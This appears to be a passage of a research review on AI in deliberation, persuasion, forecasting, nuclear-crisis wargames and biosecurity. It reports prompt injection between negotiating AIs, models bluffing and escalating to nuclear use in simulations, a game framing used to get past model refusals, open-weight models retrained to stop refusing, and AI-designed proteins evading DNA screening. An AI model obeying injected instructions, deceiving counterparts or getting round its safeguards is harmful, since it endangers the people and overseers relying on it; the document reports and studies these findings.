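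Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 British adults. In 75 of the groups, one member competed against the AI as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the other members preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

In a separate set of groups, usually of five people, agreement rose by about eight points over an hour-long session. Agreement here means the percentage-point gap between the two sides, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. An average gain of eight points is roughly equal to one person changing sides in every five groups. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge.

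The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing prison numbers rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

These results come from a 2022 language model, and a current model would probably write better statements. But better writing may not add much, because groups converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won. The procedure may therefore matter more than the AI. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions only immediately before and after the sessions, so their results don't show whether the agreement lasted.

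AI mediation between governments would be harder, because governments may lie. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that adds up how strongly people feel rewards anyone who exaggerates. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which makes exaggeration less useful but doesn't stop it. A government that wants a bigger concession can still criticise a compromise it would accept.

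*Habermolt* (2026) points out another limit, that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for them. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI models agreed more than the human groups they were imitating. If AI delegates did the same in treaty talks, they would produce drafts that ministers refused to sign.

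People may also not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who objects that a system built to maximise consensus may get in the way of free argument.

### Bargaining when either side can walk away

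Participants in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) had something closer to a veto than members of a Habermas Machine group, who didn't have to sign anything. In the experiment, 164 Americans played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey and two hostile reviews, with an AI playing the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had another volunteer as mediator, and some had none. Either side could walk away, but a seller whose dispute ended that way lost the chance of a bonus of up to $3.

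The dispute ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with the human one and 54% with none. These differences could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with the AI mediator lowering the no-deal rate by up to 25 percentage points, or raising it by up to 11, compared with no mediator. Reliably detecting a true difference of seven points would take about 800 disputes in each group, and this study had 50 to 59.

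The AI did do some of what a good mediator should. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after its messages. It may also have led to more valuable deals when the two sides had different priorities, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. An AI mediator may therefore be better at improving a deal that both sides want than at persuading somebody who is ready to leave to make one. The human mediators were untrained, so the study can't show how the AI compares with a professional.

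Other researchers have tried using AI before bargaining starts. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for a role-played quarrel between roommates by talking to an AI or a human mediator for about ten minutes. The study mainly measured how prepared and confident the students felt, which may have little to do with whether they would reach a deal.

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) uses survey answers from Israelis and Palestinians to test a method for finding possible peace terms. An agreement has eight clauses, including a settlement freeze, an amnesty for prisoners and Jerusalem as a joint capital. Each clause is either accepted or left as things stand, so there are 256 possible agreements, which software can compare almost instantly. But only leaders could sign one, and they may want something different from the people surveyed.

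AI can also do the bargaining itself. In 2022, Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make promises they are free to break. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm negotiators tended to do better, though domineering ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some tried prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message to get the other side's AI to follow them. A government would have to rule this out before it let an AI negotiate over warheads. The competition couldn't test whether anyone would keep their promises, because the deals were not binding.

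### Changing people's minds

A mistaken voter may be easier to persuade than a government with a conflicting interest. Three very large British experiments have tested how well AI persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had models argue for one side of each of 707 political issues. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament.

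| Trial | People persuaded | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues, 2025 | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | Opinions moved 9.4 points out of 100 on average | 36–42% remained after a month, for one model |
| AI against experts, 2026: opinions | 4,055 | Chat on a neutral topic | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for human persuaders (people surveyed again later) | 1.9 points for AI, 0.4 for humans, after 5–10 months |
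| AI against experts, 2026: donations | 2,888 | Professional fundraisers | People gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to AI | No detectable difference after about 4.5 months |
| Petitions, 2026 | 14,779 | Chat on a neutral topic | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed, in two studies | Signing is a single act |

AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It won mainly by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

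The AI conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Campaigners for disarmament or pandemic funding might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilize supporters than to convert opponents.

Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. In the 2025 trial, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when the researchers told it to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent evidence made it less accurate without making it more persuasive, so falsehood itself didn't seem to help. A developer could therefore insist on accuracy without making a model much less persuasive.

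Listeners are unlikely to insist on accuracy themselves. In the contest with human experts, people were about as likely to feel lied to whether few or many of a persuader's claims were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive, so accuracy gives a campaign for prevention no obvious advantage.

The fading also limits how much these conversations could shift opinion before a vote. If a tenth of voters had one such conversation ten months before a referendum, and 1.9 points of the effect remained, average opinion across the electorate would have moved by about 0.2 points. A campaign could repeat the conversations nearer the vote, but it would need people willing to discuss policy with an AI for a quarter of an hour without being paid.

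AI conversations meant to reduce hostility between political parties have also had mostly short-lived effects. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the main lasting change was in how far apart people were on the issues, and it appeared only when the AI played someone from the other side who agreed with them.

In each conversation in the British trials, the model also argued for only one side. In a real campaign, opponents can use the same models. The money the oil industry spent fighting Washington State's carbon fee would now pay for a great many conversations. If both sides are equally persuasive and reach the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out. If only the richer side can reach them, AI could make a political bottleneck worse.

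### Forecasting as well as the professionals

AI has improved fastest as a forecaster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

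Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. An official who wants a good AI forecast therefore has to know which bots to trust.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from an ongoing test. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters had already raised doubts about this test. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where data are plentiful. The Metaculus comparison avoids the first problem because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI is now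 close to the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that it couldn't compete with them.

These tests use questions that resolve within months. Nuclear experts put the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe about five times as high as superforecasters do, and no tournament will last long enough to settle who is right. A bot's good record on elections and share prices is only weak evidence that it would estimate this risk better than either group. AI forecasts should be more useful for events that make war more likely, such as a blockade of Taiwan, because forecasters can check their record on similar events and update the estimate every day.

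### Whether officials act on good advice

A forecast can help prevent a disaster only if someone acts on it. At a conference in June 2026, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock said that prominent experts have little reason to give explicit probabilities, because being wrong could damage their status (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, wanted AI predictions to inform her only up to the point of decision. Beyond these opinions, several experiments have tested what officials do with evidence.

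The most encouraging result comes from Brazil. Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported in 2021 that telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Missing knowledge is the obstacle in cases like this, where the policy is cheap and brings in money, so a mayor has little reason to refuse it.

Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 73 trials that American cities had run on their own letters and messages to residents. The cities later adopted an improved version in only 27% of cases. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending that kind of message, and little on the strength of the evidence. Since cities often don't change the wording of a letter even after their own successful trial, a health ministry may well fail to act on an AI's recommendation to build a stockpile.

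When Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information about the performance of public services, the politicians often misread it if it contradicted their views on privatisation. Giving them more evidence made this bias stronger. An AI that persuades volunteers with 37 claims may therefore not have the same effect on a minister who has already taken a position.

Experts sometimes discount correct advice from machines. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, ordinary people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without help from GPT-4. The two groups scored almost the same, but GPT-4 on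 its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Some reluctance to trust AI advice is sensible, because an adviser that is usually right can still make a disastrous mistake. In the false alarm of 1983, the Soviet officer on duty rightly distrusted his warning system. Officials need to learn when to trust an AI, which is hard for events that almost never happen.

### A trial with real vetoes

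In the experiments that used AI to mediate disputes or change people's opinions, participants had at most a few pounds or dollars at stake, and none answered to voters. A minister who accepts a compromise may lose an election, and a government that gives up missiles may regret it for decades. The trials with mayors and city staff involved real decisions, but none that needed a rival's consent.

A more informative experiment would test AI on real disputes between local governments, such as neighbouring towns that can't agree on how to pay for shared flood defences. Researchers would choose at random which disputes got an AI mediator, which got a professional human mediator and which got neither. Every council could still refuse, and its members would still face their voters. The researchers would record whether the councils signed an agreement and whether they had paid their shares two years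 later. If 40% of disputes normally end in agreement, the trial would need about 170 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

In another group, only the council that wanted to block the project would get the AI. If agreements became rarer in that group, the AI would be helping councils to obstruct as well as to compromise.

In half of the disputes, again chosen at random, the researchers could also ask each council to pay a deposit that it would lose if it broke the agreement. If AI mediation worked only with a deposit, the towns had probably lacked promises they could trust rather than good ideas. Testing that would take about four times as many disputes, so the researchers would probably have to recruit towns in several countries.

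## Simulated nuclear crises with AI decision-makers

Experiments on nuclear crises have to use invented ones. In recent years, researchers have let language models run imaginary governments and recorded how readily the models resort to nuclear weapons.

### How a crisis simulation works

Each player represents a country with a history, armed forces and aims, and sometimes a leader with a particular temperament. Every turn, the player reads what has happened so far and picks from a list of actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack. The sides often move at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. A program then works out the consequences.

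In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with 27 possible actions. One language model played all eight countries, while another described the consequences of their moves. The researchers scored every action to measure escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), who repeated part of the experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, explain that scores ran from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, so a country would need 30 peaceful steps to cancel out one nuclear attack.

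In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), AI models led two countries and chose from an escalation ladder of 30 actions. Complete surrender was scored −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. They announced a move before acting and could bluff by then choosing a different one. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raised the action by up to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

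### The early studies

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4, running each model ten times in each of three scenarios that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and tended to get into arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The raw GPT-4, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

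*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest, how aggressive the models were depended on which model was used and on whether it wrote out a team's discussion or only stated the team's decision. Payne cites the study as showing that models are more aggressive than experts, but the result changes with the method, so it can't support such a general claim.

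Elbaum and Panter found that simple instructions can make a model escalate less. They tested one small model with little safety training, in games that started calmly. When they asked it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its answers less random cut the score to 3.33. The model took about six nuclear actions over ten games without either change, and none with the de-escalation instruction. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But a government that wants to win a crisis can just as easily instruct the model to do so.

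### Payne's tournament

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Newspapers reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure counts every game in which a side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder. Steps in that range include threats to destroy cities as well as actual strikes, so the share of games with a nuclear strike may be lower. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident raised it to the top of the ladder.

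In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In open-ended games its typical peak was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game. In games with a deadline its typical peak was 900, and it won 75% of them. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and badly underestimated how far it would escalate. Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. In one deadline scenario, for example, both sides were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

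Escalation also depended on the opponent. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

Payne's rules help explain why no model made concessions. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated more, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Civilian deaths didn't count towards victory or defeat, so a model that never conceded may simply have been following a good strategy for the game.

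### Results from the second half of 2026

The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, the researchers put real countries into them, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, but between 8% and 22% recommended threatening to use them.

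The advice was also unstable. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option raised the rate by at most 8 points, and for most models the increase was too small to rule out chance.

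Jensen and colleagues also asked whether a country should cooperate with arms control agreements. Two of the models refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. But in a small follow-up, the researchers let models reject the listed answers. Models did so 14 times on arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, as a real negotiator might.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to a country in the last round of a board game. The country has nuclear weapons ready, and its opponent has none and can't retaliate. Five models launched in most runs of every version, even when their side was already winning. Others launched less often, and their decisions varied with the language used. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

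To find out why, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt in which its side was already winning and told it which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. It had launched in 40% of runs when the English prompt didn't specify a reasoning language, so a one-sentence instruction unrelated to strategy more than doubled the launch rate.

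In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, the blogger Fitoussi (2026) informally tested newer models. In one scenario, a strike on a missile battery would save 1,000 of a country's own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in an otherwise identical scenario. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. These are small samples from one person, but a government would want to know about such a bias before taking the model's advice.

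### Whether newer models escalate less

Nobody has run the same game on several generations of models, so the studies can't show a trend. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models took catastrophic actions without being instructed to, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. The newer models in Payne's games used nuclear weapons more often than those tested by Rivera and colleagues, but Payne's games were specifically about nuclear crises.

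A government can't assume that a newer model will be a calmer adviser, because differences between models of similar age are at least as large as any difference between generations. In Touchent's English game, when the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always did. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute between allies over Greenland, found that all eight models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least and Kimi K2.6 most.

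### What the games measure

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the test itself matters.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Play a whole crisis against another model | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play a crisis that ended at a fixed turn | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 games |
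| Touchent | Choose the last move against an unarmed opponent | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country in one situation | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The same model can appear peaceful in one exercise and aggressive in another. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that players' goals explain much of this difference. In their wargame, AI players that set their own goals avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, so they don't know which feature of the game mattered.

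Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The goals that models are given can't fully explain escalation, since Touchent told every model to win and some still held back. Training texts also can't fully explain differences between versions of a game, because the texts stay the same.

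The rules also shape how games end. Each of Payne's games had a winner, whereas in the AI-run scenarios that RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes, nuclear use usually stayed limited and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points to a further problem when a language model also acts as referee, since its output determines both what a country attempts and what happens as a result.

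Models may also treat a simulation as fiction. Rivera and colleagues told them that their actions would have real consequences, but this doesn't show that the models behaved as they would in a real crisis. Touchent chose a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates he reports therefore partly measure how models behave when a game is used to avoid their refusals.

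For these reasons, none of the percentages can be converted into an annual risk. No government has said that it lets a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching missiles distracts researchers from more realistic threats.

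Advice from AI is one of those threats. Elbaum and Panter report that the American government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says AI should support human judgement but not make nuclear decisions. Scale AI, which helped to build the benchmark that Jensen and colleagues used, also works on military decision software, so it has a commercial interest in distinguishing between supporting decisions and making them.

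### People with automated weapons or computer advice

Experiments with people are rarer. In 2025, Schwartz and Horowitz reported survey experiments in which respondents found a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out than if the decision was left to a person.

Computers may also change how people play. Rivera and colleagues cite research by John Emery, who found in 2021 that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. One proposed explanation is that players feel the moral weight of the decision less in automated games than when they argue face to face. The games probably differed in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of AI advice on human decisions as a question for future research. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because a president might ignore an AI's aggressive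 advice if calm but follow it if frightened.

### If every side has an AI adviser

Suppose two governments in a ten-day crisis each consult an AI once a day, and it proposes a nuclear threat 15% of the time, about the middle of the range that Jensen and colleagues found. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least one such proposal would be 96% (1 − 0.85²⁰). Answers about the same crisis would not be independent, so the real figure would be lower, and leaders could reject the proposals. But a proposal that appears in most crises may come to seem normal. If real opponents reacted like Payne's simulated ones, most of the threats that leaders did make would not make the other side back down.

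Governments could make this worse by the way they choose AI advisers. In Payne's open-ended games, the most restrained model lost every time. A defence ministry that bought the winner of games like these would tend to get a model that escalates, and its rivals would have the same reason to choose the same way. To test for restraint, a ministry would need games in which a nuclear war counts as a defeat for everyone.

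Commanders may also use AI to predict an enemy's response. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical model that estimates how China would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan, and gives a 12% chance of a nuclear reply, against either Guam or Hawaii. There has been no war between major nuclear powers to check such an estimate against. Payne's models were predicting other language models rather than people, and they underestimated their opponents by at least 200 points on the ladder in 6% to 11% of forecasts. A 200-point error is larger than the gap between all-out conventional war and a nuclear test explosion.

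Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI will amplify leaders' existing blind spots, speed up escalation and overload them with information. A government can reduce some of these dangers by asking the same question several times, comparing different models and requiring every answer to include a way to de-escalate. It can't set the instructions for its rival's AI adviser, but it can do more about deadlines, which pushed GPT-5.2 from restraint to nuclear threats and strikes. A state whose weapons would survive a first attack doesn't have to act before a deadline, whatever its adviser recommends.

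## AI's measured effects on biological risk and on emissions

Researchers can measure AI's effects on biological risk and on emissions more directly than its effects on a nuclear crisis. They can watch beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without AI, and power companies can meter the electricity a data centre uses. But the largest figures in both fields still come from surveys and models.

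### The forecast of a fivefold rise

The best-known estimates come from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. Some of the other AI abilities in the survey raised the median by about as much.

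Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, when the institute checked with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention research group. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a present risk of 1.5% a year.

But someone who imagined AI passing the test may also have imagined it helping a beginner do hands-on lab work, which is a different ability. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute surveyed another 77 people after o3 had passed. Their median estimate for a similar event was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but the second result is hard to reconcile with a fivefold rise.

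The 2025 survey also asked about safeguards, in a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if three measures were in force:

- Developers keep the weights of the strongest models private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.
- Developers protect their models against jailbreaks.
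- Major economies legally require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the 0.4% figure applies only if all of them are adopted, and better AI doesn't bring that about by itself. The first condition is already unmet, because several companies publish the weights of strong models, and users can train these models to stop refusing requests. More of the protection therefore depends on DNA suppliers.

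### Rules on DNA orders

A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Many of the largest suppliers already do this voluntarily, according to GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. The letter's signatories want Congress to make screening compulsory, so that firms can't undercut their competitors by skipping it.

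On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Benchtop machines must not run jobs that the software hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

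The US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise it. Biosecurity specialists quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, mostly welcome the policy but see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worries that buyers could evade the length threshold by splitting up their orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

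Two bills before Congress would go further. The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write binding rules for suppliers. Even if Congress passed such a law early in 2027, the rules might not be issued until 2028, the year of the experts' forecast.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. That would avoid the need for consensus, which has held up the Pandemic Agreement.

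Partial coverage would still help if suppliers report what they find. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Suppose exactly 80% did, and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order. A buyer who approached one supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting through. A buyer who approached three would be more likely to get an order through, but would also have a 98% chance of being detected by at least one of them. Whether detection stopped the attack would depend on how quickly the supplier told the police and whether the police acted.

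AI has also made screening harder. In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that some screening software missed them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

### Beginners with AI in the laboratory

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do because of AI help. Trials of it have mostly tested written plans or answers to questions, and few have put people in a laboratory. The table combines the main results, including those listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) and those from the computer-based trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

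| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence that AI helped |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10, five of them with AI | Laboratory | AI group did somewhat better; too small to be sure |
| Active Site, run in 2025 and published in 2026 | 153, of whom 77 had AI | Laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Computer-based trial, 2026 | 57 | Questions and coding | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI |

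*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, an eight-week study by the non-profit Active Site. Participants had little laboratory experience and were given a series of tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

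With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. Reliably detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group. AI may have helped people get part of the way. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages, and Hong and colleagues' best estimate across all the tasks is that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

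One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that only 29 went into the laboratory with a workable plan. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56.

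If all 60 people who reached the planning stage had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better at the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current AI can help a beginner.

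Forecasters had expected much more from the 2025 models. The median forecast in Parry and colleagues' survey was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that people with AI succeeded five times as often as people without it.

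No such trial has yet settled the matter for newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small test that compared novices using its Beam model with novices using a rival's. But the novices only wrote plans, and there were too few of them for a statistically significant result. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

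People with some university training in biology may also be more important to watch than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they could gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The published laboratory trials provide almost no evidence about them.

### Detection, drugs and vaccines

Defenders can use AI too, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that these defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat. Defenders have had a few successes with AI so far.

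Automated searches of news and health reports can detect an outbreak early. At the end of December 2019, two such systems, BlueDot and HealthMap, picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. ProMED, a network of human specialists, issued a warning at about the same time, so the software provided little advantage. China locked Wuhan down more than three weeks later. Automated detection can also be inaccurate. In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to track influenza, estimated the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness at about twice the official figure, and Google later closed it.

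AI's clearest contribution to treatment is baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In February 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing medicines that might work against Covid and proposed this one. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. This took only nine months because the drug already existed and doctors knew its side effects. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, which had more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12.4% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13.6% of those who did not, or about one death prevented for every 80 patients treated.

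Computer-designed vaccines have also come into use. In June 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine built from proteins that University of Washington scientists had designed by computer, using methods older than today's AI. By then most South Koreans had already received other Covid vaccines, and the manufacturer paused production within months because demand was so low.

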